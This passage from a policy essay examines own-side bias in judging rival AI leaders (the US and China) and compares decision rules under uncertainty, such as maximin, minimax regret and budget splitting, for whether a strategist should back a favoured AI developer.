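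The researchers found the same pattern in surveys of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Each group thought hatred was the main reason for the other side's violence. But the Palestinians rated love and hatred almost equally as their own side's motives (3.34 and 3.29), so the tendency to see one's own side as driven more by love than hatred varies considerably in size. In another sample of Israelis, those who saw Palestinians as driven mostly by hatred were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was modest (−0.23), and it doesn't show which attitude came first.

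In the last study, Waytz and colleagues asked 331 Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties' motives, and offered half of them money for judging the other party accurately. Without the offer, people rated their opponents 5.27 for hatred and 3.89 for love. With it, the scores were 4.35 and 4.70. Some of the original hostility may therefore have been a way of expressing dislike. But nobody can observe a party's motives directly, so people offered money may also have given whatever answers they thought the researchers would mark as correct. The researchers use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people respond, not necessarily an error.

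### Why mistakes tend to favour the hawk

In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue that nearly all the common errors of judgement favour hawkish views. They imagine a leader who hears advice from a hawk and a dove, and list seven biases that would make the hawk sound more convincing than he should.

One such bias is the tendency to explain what other people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. In one experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They tended to assume that the essays reflected the writers' own views, even when they knew the positions had been assigned. People attribute a rival's hostile acts to its nature and its friendly acts to pressure, so whatever the rival does seems to confirm what they already believed. Somebody who thinks this way about China will see a new data centre as proof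 of a race and a proposal for global AI rules as a trick to slow the Americans down.

Another bias concerns choices made in stages. Kahneman and Renshon describe a game in which players have a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second round, where they can take a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45. Players must choose before the game starts, and 74 per cent took the sure $30. But when the experimenters offered the same odds in one step, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, 58 per cent preferred the chance of $45. In the first version, people treated the $30 as certain even though they would probably never reach the second round.

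Kahneman and Renshon think Israeli hawks made this mistake in the 1970s. The hawks argued that Israel should keep the Sinai, which it had captured from Egypt, because the territory would be invaluable in another war. That was true, but giving it back also made another war less likely, and decades of peace suggest that this mattered more. The AI version of the argument is that if somebody is going to have a decisive strategic advantage, it had better be us. Anyone who prefers her own side can agree with this without considering how much her help adds to the chance of catastrophe.

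Kahneman and Renshon concede that rivals often are hostile, and that in the 1930s more politicians should have blamed Hitler's actions on his character and fewer on the Treaty of Versailles. They don't claim the pattern holds without exception, and they have no deep explanation for it. Most of the underlying experiments did not involve conflicts between states. So their work is a reason to suspect that a strategist's errors lean towards backing her own side, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

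### Who promoted the race, and what they gained

Strategists also rely on what other people tell them about a rival, and some of those people have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story of a US-China race from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

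Some advocates of US leadership in AI later benefited financially. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a bigger Pentagon budget to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in an essay on AI that the free world's survival was at stake. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

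Other companies have cited the race with China as an argument against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and one of OpenAI's founders launched a political fund, partly to oppose policies that they say would help China win. The fund raised over $100 million.

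Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about how America can win in AI. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, wants tighter controls on chip exports. Each position suits the company that holds it, so a strategist should give little weight to either company's word and look at the evidence it offers.

But people can profit from a belief that is true. Transformer accepts that some advocates have sincere and legitimate fears, and Aschenbrenner may have invested as he did because he believed his own essay. Transformer has interests too, which it discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also paid for work at RAND and another think tank that the article credits with shaping policy under Joe Biden. The article draws on a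 forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also relied on Ó hÉigeartaigh when they denied that China was racing to AGI, so a strategist who reads both has heard from only one group of researchers.

### Judging the same record under another name

The simplest check is to change the name on a record and see whether the verdict changes. Tarrant, Branscombe and colleagues (2012), in *Social identity and perceptions of torture*, gave British and American readers a news report about the torture of a terrorist suspect. Some readers believed their own country's security services had done it, and others believed another country's had. Those who believed their own country was responsible thought the torture more justified. They also felt less empathy for the victim in one study and blamed him more in the other. Branscombe told the American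 radio network NPR (2014) that people change the standard for how severe a harm is when their own group is responsible.

People judge proposals partly by which side they come from. In an experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, Israeli Jews gave a peace plan written by Israelis a lower rating when they thought it came from the Palestinians.

A strategist can copy this design. First she writes down the standards she will use, so she can't adjust them later. Then a colleague prepares a short record of each actor's conduct in two versions, one with the real names and one with the names exchanged. Different people should score the two versions, because anybody who saw both could make the answers match. If the same conduct scores higher under one name than the other, the difference is a rough measure of the panel's bias.

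An American reader could check for this bias by asking how she would have scored American actions if the government had been China's and the company DeepSeek. Good test cases include the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users and OpenAI's slowness to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

Some of the change in her answer might be reasonable. An American company can challenge an order in court with some chance of winning, but a Chinese company probably can't. If that is why she judges the two cases differently, she should write the chance of a successful challenge into the record and have the panel score it again. Well-informed judges may recognise famous events whatever names the record uses, so the check works better with less well-known events.

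### Asking people in other countries, and in the rival's

Kahneman and Renshon define an unbiased judgement as that of a knowledgeable observer with no stake in the matter. Everyone has some stake in who leads in AI, but people in third countries have less of one than Americans or Chinese people do.

*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports how many people trust each power to regulate AI effectively. Pew, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries in the first four months of 2025, and it also polled Americans. It did not poll people in China.

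| Share who trust each to regulate AI effectively | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 44% | 13% | 43% |
| Median of all 25 countries | 37% | 27% | 53% |

Americans trust their own country 31 points more than China. Across the countries surveyed, the gap between median trust in the two is 10 points. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trust China than distrust it, and at least half also trust the United States. So people outside America mostly agree with Americans about which of the two is better, but see much less difference between them. They also prefer the European Union to both, although hardly anyone expects the EU to lead in AI.

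People don't always favour their own country. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55 per cent trust their own country to do this, with 89 per cent in India and 22 per cent in Greece. In most countries, supporters of the governing party trust their country more than other people do. In the United States, 54 per cent of Republicans trust their country, against 36 per cent of Democrats. For many people, "one's own side" seems to be a party at least as much as a country, so an American strategist's score for her own government may depend on who won the last election.

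Trust in regulation also differs from conditional value, since a government could regulate AI effectively and still use it to crush dissent. A better panel would consist of people who know something about both countries, and would answer the questions that matter for the score, such as how likely each power is to abuse an advantage nobody could check. The strategist should ask them to rate several possible leaders at once, including the EU and an international project, because the war study suggests that people exaggerate less when they have to consider everyone.

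Panel members from the rival's own country can say how an American step would look to them, though they have their own bias and, in China, may not feel free to criticise the government. In 1950 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, believed the Chinese could not possibly see the American advance through Korea towards their border as a threat, but China sent in almost 800,000 troops. A strategist who knows that her own side wants a lead only for safety may find it equally hard to imagine that anyone doubts it.

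She can't replace these panels by imagining the rival's point of view herself. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which people who spent several minutes thinking about the other players' motives and strategies in a computer game became more suspicious of their partners. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers on how Chinese and Americans perceive each other, warns that empathy and perspective taking carry their own risks. Talking it over with colleagues may not help either. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer reports a large experiment in which groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they got new information.

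### Listing what one's own side would do with unchecked power

Most people can easily describe what a rival might do if nobody could stop it. They find this harder for their own side, because they think of its leaders as bound by laws that a decisive strategic advantage might make irrelevant. The strategist should therefore list what her own side might do with such an advantage and, for each item, name who would give the order, who would carry it out once machines had replaced soldiers and clerks, and who could refuse.

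For a democratic government, the list might include monitoring every citizen's messages, postponing an election during an emergency, ignoring a court, or forcing smaller countries to accept its terms. For a company, it might include using its best AI system to win elections for friendly politicians. She should do the exercise with the leader from her own side she trusts least, since a lead in AI can outlast an administration.

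Spelling out possibilities tends to make them seem more likely, so a strategist who lists only her own side's possible crimes will judge that side too harshly. She should list good and bad uses of power for both actors, and spend the same time on each.

### Shrinking the gap

These checks may suggest that a gap between two scores is too wide without showing how wide it should be. Statisticians adjust noisy estimates by moving them part of the way towards their average, and a strategist can do the same with her scores to see how far they can move before her advice changes.

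Take the illustrative example again, with every figure unchanged except the rival's conditional value, which is now 0.3. The favoured actor's is still 0.8. Doing nothing is worth

$$0.80 \times (0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3) = 0.48$$

and backing is worth

$$0.75 \times (0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3) = 0.4875$$

so the strategist should back the favoured actor. The two scores average 0.55 and the gap between them is 0.5. Now keep the average at 0.55 and let the gap be $g$, so that the favoured actor scores $0.55 + g/2$ and the rival $0.55 - g/2$. Putting these into the formula gives

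$$V(\text{do nothing}) = 0.80\,(0.55 + 0.1g) = 0.44 + 0.08g$$

$$V(\text{back}) = 0.75\,(0.55 + 0.2g) = 0.4125 + 0.15g$$

The two are equal when $0.07g = 0.0275$, which makes $g$ about 0.393, or about 21 per cent smaller than 0.5. If the strategist has overstated the gap by more than that, she should not back the favoured actor.

| Cut in the gap (illustrative figures) | Favoured actor | Rival | Do nothing | Back the favoured actor |
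|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.4800 | **0.4875** |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.4720 | **0.4725** |
| 30% | 0.725 | 0.375 | **0.4680** | 0.4650 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.425 | **0.4600** | 0.4500 |

The usual rule is to cut the gap by the fraction $e^2/(e^2 + d^2)$, where $e$ is the typical size of the strategist's errors and $d$ is the typical size of the real differences between leaders. If her errors are half as large as the differences, she should cut the gap by 20 per cent, and the advice still holds, but only just. If they are two thirds as large, she should cut it by about 31 per cent, and the advice no longer holds. Her errors seem likely to be larger still, because well-informed people disagree so much about individual leaders.

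That rule assumes that she is as likely to err in one direction as the other. Somebody who belongs to the favoured side probably overestimates the gap, and should cut it by more. The Pew figures may give a rough idea of how much more, since the gap between the two medians is only about a third of the American one. A strategist who shrank her gap in proportion would cut it by 68 per cent. This would reverse the advice even if she had started with the rival at 0.1, where a cut of about 54 per cent is enough. The survey asked about regulation, so it doesn't establish 68 per cent as the right correction, but it suggests that 21 per cent is a small one.

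Holding the average fixed assumes that she has overrated her own side and underrated the rival by the same amount. If she has only underrated the rival, the advice reverses when the rival's score rises from 0.3 to about 0.38, which narrows the gap by 16 per cent. If she has only overrated her own side, it reverses when the favoured actor's score falls from 0.8 to about 0.63, which narrows the gap by about a third. In the earlier breakdown of the illustrative scores, that fall would mean raising the favoured actor's chance of abusing power from 0.1 to about 0.27 and lowering the chance of a comfortable and open future by the same amount. She can compare the 0.27 figure with her list of what her own side might do.

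### When the gap is real

Some governments are much worse than others, and a method that always narrowed the difference would have given bad advice in 1939. Cutting the difference to zero would also settle the question in advance, because if both actors have the same score, helping one of them gains nothing, and a strategist should reject any help that adds danger, whoever the rival is. Giving both the same score is also a judgement, and it would have been wrong to judge the Nazi and British governments equally good leaders.

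Outsiders can also share the same error. In the war study, people from the other countries gave the United States 27 per cent of the credit for the victory and the Soviet Union 20 per cent. Yet the Soviet Union lost about 1.1 million soldiers at Stalingrad alone, more than twice as many as the United States lost in the whole war, and the British historian Richard Overy wrote that few would now deny that the Soviet effort was the most important factor in Germany's defeat. Roediger and colleagues suspect that American films and novels have shaped what everyone remembers. The Russians claimed the most credit and also did best on the factual questions. Their claim is probably too high, but it may be closer to the truth than the outsiders' estimate, even though the Russians showed the largest apparent bias.

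Opinions about AI also depend on general likes and dislikes, not only on knowledge of countries' AI laws. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, against 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. In Spain, 54 per cent of adults under 35 trust China to regulate AI, compared with 21 per cent of those aged 50 and over. A third-country panel is useful because its errors are likely to differ from the strategist's, but it is less useful where both have absorbed the same films, news and grievances.

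A justified gap between the two sides' scores should therefore rest on facts that the rival's defenders also accept, such as whether citizens can vote a leader out, and it should remain when the two sides' names are swapped. It should also change with the evidence. Before looking at the news, a strategist can write down what would make her raise the rival's score by 0.1 and what would make her lower her own side's by the same amount. If she can't think of anything, or if friendly and hostile acts by the rival both make her more certain, the gap probably comes from loyalty.

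On these tests, the part of the American advantage that comes from institutions looks largely justified. China's defenders tend to argue that the party governs well, and few claim that the public could remove it. The part that comes from beliefs about what Chinese leaders want looks much weaker. It depends on guesses about motives, where the evidence of bias is strongest, and partly on a story that companies have paid to spread. A strategist could reasonably keep most of the first part and give the second much less weight.

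She should correct for own-side bias only once. If she has already replaced her own scores with those of a panel from third countries, she has no reason to shrink the gap between the scores again for that bias, though she may still shrink it for ordinary error. Correcting twice would bring back the automatic even-handedness she was trying to avoid.

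## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

After correcting for bias, a strategist may still be unable to rule out several pairs of scores, and may have no good reason to call one pair 30 per cent likely rather than 60. To calculate expected value, she must pick a figure anyway. Other decision rules do not need one, and they can lead to different advice about backing an AI leader.

Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known reason for wanting such rules in his 1961 article, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) retell his thought experiment in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. Anyone who correctly guesses the colour of a ball drawn from an urn wins $100. People usually don't care which colour they bet on, but they would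 rather bet on urn A. No single probability fits these choices. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than on black from B must think that black has less than an even chance in B. The same reasoning applies to red, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

Some theorists call it a mistake to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Others think it is reasonable and have worked out rules for doing so.

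### Three options and three states

Decision theorists use the word "state" for one complete description of whatever the decision-maker cannot control. In the illustrative example, suppose there are three states, which differ only in how well each actor would behave as leader:

- **Harsh rival.** The favoured actor's conditional value is 0.8 and the rival's is 0.1.
- **Mild rival.** The favoured actor's is 0.8 and the rival's is 0.5.
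- **Wrong favourite.** The favoured actor's is 0.3 and the rival's is 0.6. Perhaps a faction seizes the favoured actor's AI, while the rival would have governed tolerably.

The strategist also has a third option, which is to cut the risk of catastrophe under any leader, for example by paying for safety research that every developer can use. This leaves the favoured actor's chance of leading at 0.6 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.20 to 0.18. Doing nothing and backing the favoured actor keep their earlier figures. If the rival is harsh, cutting risk is worth

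$$0.82 \times (0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1) = 0.4264$$

and the other values follow in the same way.

| Illustrative values | Harsh rival | Mild rival | Wrong favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4160 | 0.5440 | 0.3360 |
| Back the favoured actor | **0.4425** | 0.5325 | 0.2925 |
| Cut risk | 0.4264 | **0.5576** | **0.3444** |

### Removing options that are worse everywhere

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Here cutting risk dominates doing nothing, so the strategist can drop doing nothing without knowing how likely any state is. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports that decision theorists agree on dropping dominated options but on little about how to choose among the rest. He writes that once no remaining option dominates another, nobody can claim that a choice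 is optimal, only that it is reasonable.

Dominance is only as reliable as the figures for each option. If the safety work also slowed the favoured actor, cutting its chance of leading from 0.60 to 0.58, doing nothing would be slightly better in the harsh-rival state, and the strategist would have to reconsider that option.

Backing is better than cutting risk only if the rival is harsh. It gains 0.0161 in that state, loses 0.0251 if the rival is mild and loses 0.0519 if she has the wrong favourite. Suppose that she uses expected value and gives the wrong-favourite state no chance at all. She should still back the favoured actor only if she thinks a harsh rival is more than about 61 per cent likely:

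$$\frac{0.0251}{0.0251 + 0.0161} \approx 0.61$$

If she rules out a mild rival instead, the threshold is about 76 per cent. So she may not need an exact probability. If she is confident that the chance of a harsh rival is well below 61 per cent, she can reject backing on these figures without using another rule.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in a 1950 book. In a passage that Gilboa and Schmeidler quote, he calls it a reasonable solution, in general, when the decision-maker has no probabilities for the states. In the example, every option does worst in the wrong-favourite state. The values there are 0.3360 for doing nothing, 0.2925 for backing and 0.3444 for cutting risk, so cutting risk is the maximin choice.

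Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, complained that it was too pessimistic to consider only worst cases. According to Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, he instead suggested what became minimax regret. An option's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the best option in that state. The strategist chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

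| Illustrative regrets | Harsh rival | Mild rival | Wrong favourite | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.0265 | 0.0136 | 0.0084 | 0.0265 |
| Back the favoured actor | 0 | 0.0251 | 0.0519 | 0.0519 |
| Cut risk | 0.0161 | 0 | 0 | **0.0161** |

Minimax regret therefore leads to the same choice as maximin. Even if the rival turns out to be harsh, a strategist who cut risk has given up only 0.0161 compared with backing.

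Part of regret's appeal is that it measures how much the choice matters in each state. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), a paper on infrastructure investment, points out that a planner who looks only at the worst costs may base the decision on a disaster that the choice would barely affect. A lecture from TU Delft (2010) recommends regret for elected officials, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. A minister who helped the wrong AI leader would have to do so too, unless the result was a catastrophe that left no one to hold the minister to account.

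The review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) finds that the minimax approach is the most widely used in the theory of choosing policies from data. That is weak evidence that it is right, since economists, according to the review, tend to pick the measure of loss that lets them prove results.

### When backing works better

The rules agreed because backing achieved little. Suppose the strategist finds a more effective way to back the favoured actor, which raises the actor's chance of leading to 0.8 and the chance of catastrophe only to 0.22. The figures for the other two options stay the same.

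| Illustrative figures, with more effective backing | Harsh rival | Mild rival | Wrong favourite | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4160 | 0.5440 | 0.3360 | 0.3360 | 0.0988 |
| Back the favoured actor | 0.5148 | 0.5772 | 0.2808 | 0.2808 | **0.0636** |
| Cut risk | 0.4264 | 0.5576 | 0.3444 | **0.3444** | 0.0884 |

By minimax regret the strategist should now back the favoured actor, but by maximin she should still cut risk. Backing is better in two of the three states, and by a wide margin if the rival is harsh. Maximin compares only the worst value of each option, and these are all in the wrong-favourite state, so the maximin choice would still be to cut risk even if backing turned a harsh-rival future from miserable into excellent.

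*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a case in which maximin stops responding to evidence. A planner knows the value of the present policy but only a range for the value of a proposed one, and the bottom of that range is below the present policy's value. Under maximin she should always keep the present policy, whatever the data show. The AI strategist's position is slightly different, because doing nothing lets the race continue, and the value of that is uncertain too. But whenever backing a leader carries the lowest possible outcome, evidence of greater benefits in other states likewise has no effect on what maximin recommends.

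A defender of maximin could reply that the choice of an AI leader may be impossible to reverse, and that extra care about the worst case is worth some average loss. This is a fair reason to weigh bad states heavily, but it doesn't explain why the other states should count for nothing. Maximin also makes the strategist's choice depend on the worst state on her list. Suppose she adds an invented fourth state, in which the rival is harsh and AI systems escape control 98 per cent of the time, whichever option she takes. Backing is worth 0.0132 in that state and cutting risk 0.0104. Each is now the lowest value for its option, so under maximin she should back the favoured actor. If she thought that safety work would raise the chance of survival there from 2 to 3 per cent, she should cut risk instead. Her choice would depend on a guess about a nearly hopeless world, although the largest regrets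 would be the same as before.

She also cannot treat catastrophe as a state. If one column of the table were "catastrophe happens whatever anyone does", every option would score 0 there, and maximin would rank them all equally.

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, suggested a compromise in notes that *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) dates to 1951. His rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes, with more weight on the best outcome the more optimistic the decision-maker is. With the more effective backing, the strategist would prefer backing to cutting risk only if she put more than about 76 per cent of the weight on the best case. The rule avoids extreme pessimism, but it ignores every outcome between the best and the worst, and she cannot determine from the evidence about AI leaders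 how optimistic to be.

### Probabilities within limits

Most strategists know something about the probabilities, even if they can't settle on one figure. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, maxmin expected utility, uses that partial knowledge. The decision-maker keeps every set of probabilities she considers possible, works out each option's expected value under each set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

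This explains the choices people make between the urns. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks the chance of drawing black from urn B could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. At worst, a bet on either colour from urn B has a 0.3 chance of winning, which makes it worth $30 to her if she cares only about the average amount won. A bet on urn A is worth $50, so she prefers urn A for both colours, as most people do.

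In the illustrative example with the more effective backing, suppose the strategist is sure only that the wrong-favourite state is no more than 40 per cent likely. For both live options, the worst set of probabilities that fits this belief is 40 per cent on the wrong favourite and 60 per cent on a harsh rival. Backing is then worth

$$0.4 \times 0.2808 + 0.6 \times 0.5148 = 0.4212$$

and cutting risk is worth

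$$0.4 \times 0.3444 + 0.6 \times 0.4264 = 0.3936$$

so she should back the favoured actor. She should cut risk only if she allows the wrong-favourite state a chance of more than about 58 per cent. If she allows every possible set of probabilities, including certainty that she has the wrong favourite, the rule becomes maximin. If she allows only one set, it becomes ordinary expected value.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if by this rule. Most of the conditions are routine. For instance, preferences must be consistent, and an option with better results in every state must not rank lower. Two of them do the distinctive work:

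- **Certainty-independence.** If you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after mixing each of them, in the same proportions, with an outcome that does not depend on the state.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two options seem equally good to you, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

If a person facing urn B tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, she has an even chance of winning however many black balls there are, so the toss protects her against the unknown mix. Under the stronger independence condition of standard expected utility theory, she could gain nothing by hedging in this way. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the condition so that hedging can have value. Their main disagreement with the standard theory is over whether valuing such a hedge is rational. Their proof can't settle this, because someone who rejects uncertainty aversion has no reason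 to accept the rule.

Their rule can also recommend an option that does worse under some of the probabilities the strategist takes seriously. If the chance of the wrong favourite is 40 per cent, and the rival is mild otherwise, backing is worth 0.4586 and cutting risk is worth 0.4723. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* therefore calls a choice "objectively rational" if it has the higher expected value under every set of probabilities in the collection, and "subjectively rational" if it only has the higher minimum expected value. With the more effective backing, the strategist can call backing objectively rational only if she is sure that the chance of the wrong favourite is below about 24 per cent. If her upper limit is between that and 58 per cent, her choice is defensible, but a colleague who accepts all of her limits could still reasonably disagree with it.

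The strategist still needs a basis for the limits. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. It is a very strong assumption that her favoured actor is exactly 12 per cent likely to turn out worse than the rival. The assumption that the probability is no more than 40 per cent is weaker, and people who would never agree on 12 per cent might accept it.

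### Splitting the budget

So far the strategist has had to choose one option outright. Manski has long argued that a planner who doesn't know which of two policies is better may do well to use some of each. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) gives an extreme case, an invented disease called x-pox. Everybody in a community catches it, and it kills anyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that one works, but not which. Both together are fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half of the people, half are certain to live. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

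Minimax regret comes down on the side of splitting. In the illustrative example with the more effective backing, let $z$ be the share of the strategist's budget that goes to backing, with the rest going to cutting risk, and suppose that the results average in proportion to the money. If the rival is harsh, she regrets the part that she spent on cutting risk, and her regret is $0.0884(1-z)$. If she has the wrong favourite, she regrets the part that she spent on backing, and her regret is $0.0636z$. The larger of these two amounts is smallest when they are equal:

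$$z = \frac{0.0884}{0.0884 + 0.0636} \approx 0.58$$

So she should put about 58 per cent of the budget into backing. Her maximum regret is then about 0.037, compared with 0.0636 if she spends everything on backing. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general result for two options when the decision-maker doesn't know which is better. If $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the largest amounts by which each option can beat the other, the smallest achievable maximum regret is $M_aM_b/(M_a+M_b)$, and a mixture is always needed to achieve it. Even in the original version of the example, where backing looked like a poor idea, she would put about 24 per cent of the budget into it under this rule.

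The calculation for the AI race depends on averaging the results, and the comparison with x-pox is weakest here. For his medical cases, Manski (2026) requires that one person's treatment not affect anyone else's outcome. Half a community can then live because of its treatment while the other half dies. The AI race has one outcome that everyone shares, and money spent on one part of it can undo the work of another. For example, backing a leader might provoke the rival whose cooperation a safety programme needs.

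Suppose, for example, that the danger rises in proportion to spending on backing, but the favoured actor's chance of leading improves only once that spending passes 60 per cent of the budget, because a smaller sum doesn't buy enough chips to change who is ahead. If the strategist spends 58 per cent on backing, she adds to the danger without improving that chance. Her regret if the rival is harsh is about 0.100, which is worse than under either pure option. Manski addresses this sort of difficulty in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009), where he argues that minimax regret still favours a split in a large class of problems beyond the simplest ones, but the strategist has to check whether hers is one of them.

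She could get true averages by choosing at random, backing the favoured actor with probability 0.58 and cutting risk otherwise. But few governments would want to admit that they had chosen their AI policy at random, and after the draw she would have put everything into one option.

Splitting also helps when there is time to learn. If x-pox arrived in two waves, the agency could use both treatments in the first wave and then give everyone in the second wave whatever had worked. A strategist can learn some things this way, such as whether the rival responds to modest help for its competitor. But she can't learn in time how either actor would use a decisive strategic advantage, which is what the three states differ on.

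### An option that nobody takes

Minimax regret has an odd feature that matters a good deal here, and it appears when we add the option of backing the rival to the example with the more effective backing. This option mirrors backing the favoured actor, and gives the favoured actor a 0.4 chance of leading and the world a 0.22 chance of catastrophe. The values of backing the rival are 0.2964 if the rival is harsh, 0.4836 if the rival is mild and 0.3744 if the strategist has the wrong favourite.

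She wouldn't choose it. Its largest regret is 0.2184, by far the highest of the four, and its worst value is lower than that of cutting risk. Its expected value is higher than that of cutting risk only if she thinks the wrong-favourite state is at least 71 per cent likely. But it is the best option in that state, so including it increases the other options' regret there.

| Largest regret, illustrative figures | Without the option to back the rival | With it |
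|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.0988 | 0.0988 |
| Back the favoured actor | **0.0636** | 0.0936 |
| Cut risk | 0.0884 | **0.0884** |
| Back the rival | not available | 0.2184 |

An option that she rejects has changed her advice from backing the favoured actor to cutting risk. If she can split her budget, the same option lowers the share spent on backing the favoured actor from 58 to about 38 per cent.

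Critics find it unacceptable that adding a third option can change how minimax regret ranks the other two. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) lists "expansion consistency", which rules out such changes, among the plausible conditions on a rule for choosing without probabilities. Expected value and maximin both meet this condition.

One reply is that the added option is informative because it shows how much better the world could have done if the decision-maker had bet the other way, which matters to anyone who cares about regret. This seems right for someone who could have backed either side, such as a government outside both blocs choosing whose chips and models to buy. It is much less convincing for an American official who would never consider helping China to lead. A sensible precaution is to list the options before calculating anything,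 and to include only those the decision-maker is able and willing to take. This stops an analyst from getting the answer she wants by adding a decoy, but two honest analysts working for different governments will still have different lists and may reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

Maximin also handles the extra option badly if the strategist can split her budget. Under maximin, she would give about half the money to the rival and spend the rest on cutting risk, because helping the rival improves the state she fears most more than any other option does. Few people would accept that as a reason to fund a leader they distrust.

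### What goes on the list of states

One response to ignorance is to give every state the same probability and choose the option with the highest expected value, which philosophers call the Laplace rule. With the more effective backing, the rule recommends backing the favoured actor, by 0.4576 to 0.4428. If the strategist then splits the wrong-favourite state into two, one in which military officers seize the favoured actor's AI and one in which company executives do, all the values stay the same, but the two bad states now carry half of the probability instead of a third. The rule then recommends cutting risk, by 0.4182 to 0.4134, although she has learned nothing new about the world.

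Maximin and minimax regret don't have this flaw, since listing a state twice changes neither the worst outcome nor the largest regret. But Gustafsson proves that every rule has to give something up. His argument needs only three options and three states:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If X and Y are the only options and B and C count as a single state, X gives 2 in one state and 1 in the other, and Y gives the reverse. Someone with no idea which state is more likely should therefore be indifferent between them. If splitting a state makes no difference, she should still be indifferent when B and C are separate. Y and Z also differ only in which states their results fall in, so she should be indifferent between those too. If adding an option never changes a ranking, and indifference carries over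 from one pair to the next, she must be indifferent between X and Z, even though Z is better than X in state B and no worse in any other state.

So no rule can satisfy all of these conditions. The Laplace rule violates the one about splitting states. Maximin violates dominance, because it ranks X and Z equally when both have a worst result of 1. Minimax regret violates dominance and the condition about added options. Dominitz and Manski remove dominated options before they apply any rule. This handles cases like X and Z, but by Gustafsson's theorem some other condition must then fail. Studies of this kind go back at least to *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum in which the mathematician John Milnor compared several rules by the conditions they meet.

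Gustafsson concludes that people shouldn't reject the Laplace rule just because it depends on how they divide up the states. He wants a principle for deciding which divisions are real, and suggests counting two states as different only if some possible option would turn out differently in them. By that test, the coup by officers and the coup by executives are different states, since a law that let soldiers refuse illegal orders would help against only one of them. He admits that the number of states would probably become very large.

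Even without that explosion, the strategist has to decide how bad a future to include in her list of states. In the example with more effective backing and no option of backing the rival, she gave the rival 0.1 in its worst state and the favoured actor 0.3 in its worst. If she lowers the favoured actor's score in the wrong-favourite state to 0.1 as well, the regret from backing rises to 0.09, which is more than the 0.0884 from cutting risk, and minimax regret now favours cutting risk. The advice to back the favoured actor therefore depends on her assuming that her own side at its worst would be better than the rival at its worst. She may have grounds for that, such as courts and elections that would survive a change of leader. Without such grounds, her list of states is biased towards her own side, even though she took care to keep that bias out of the scores.

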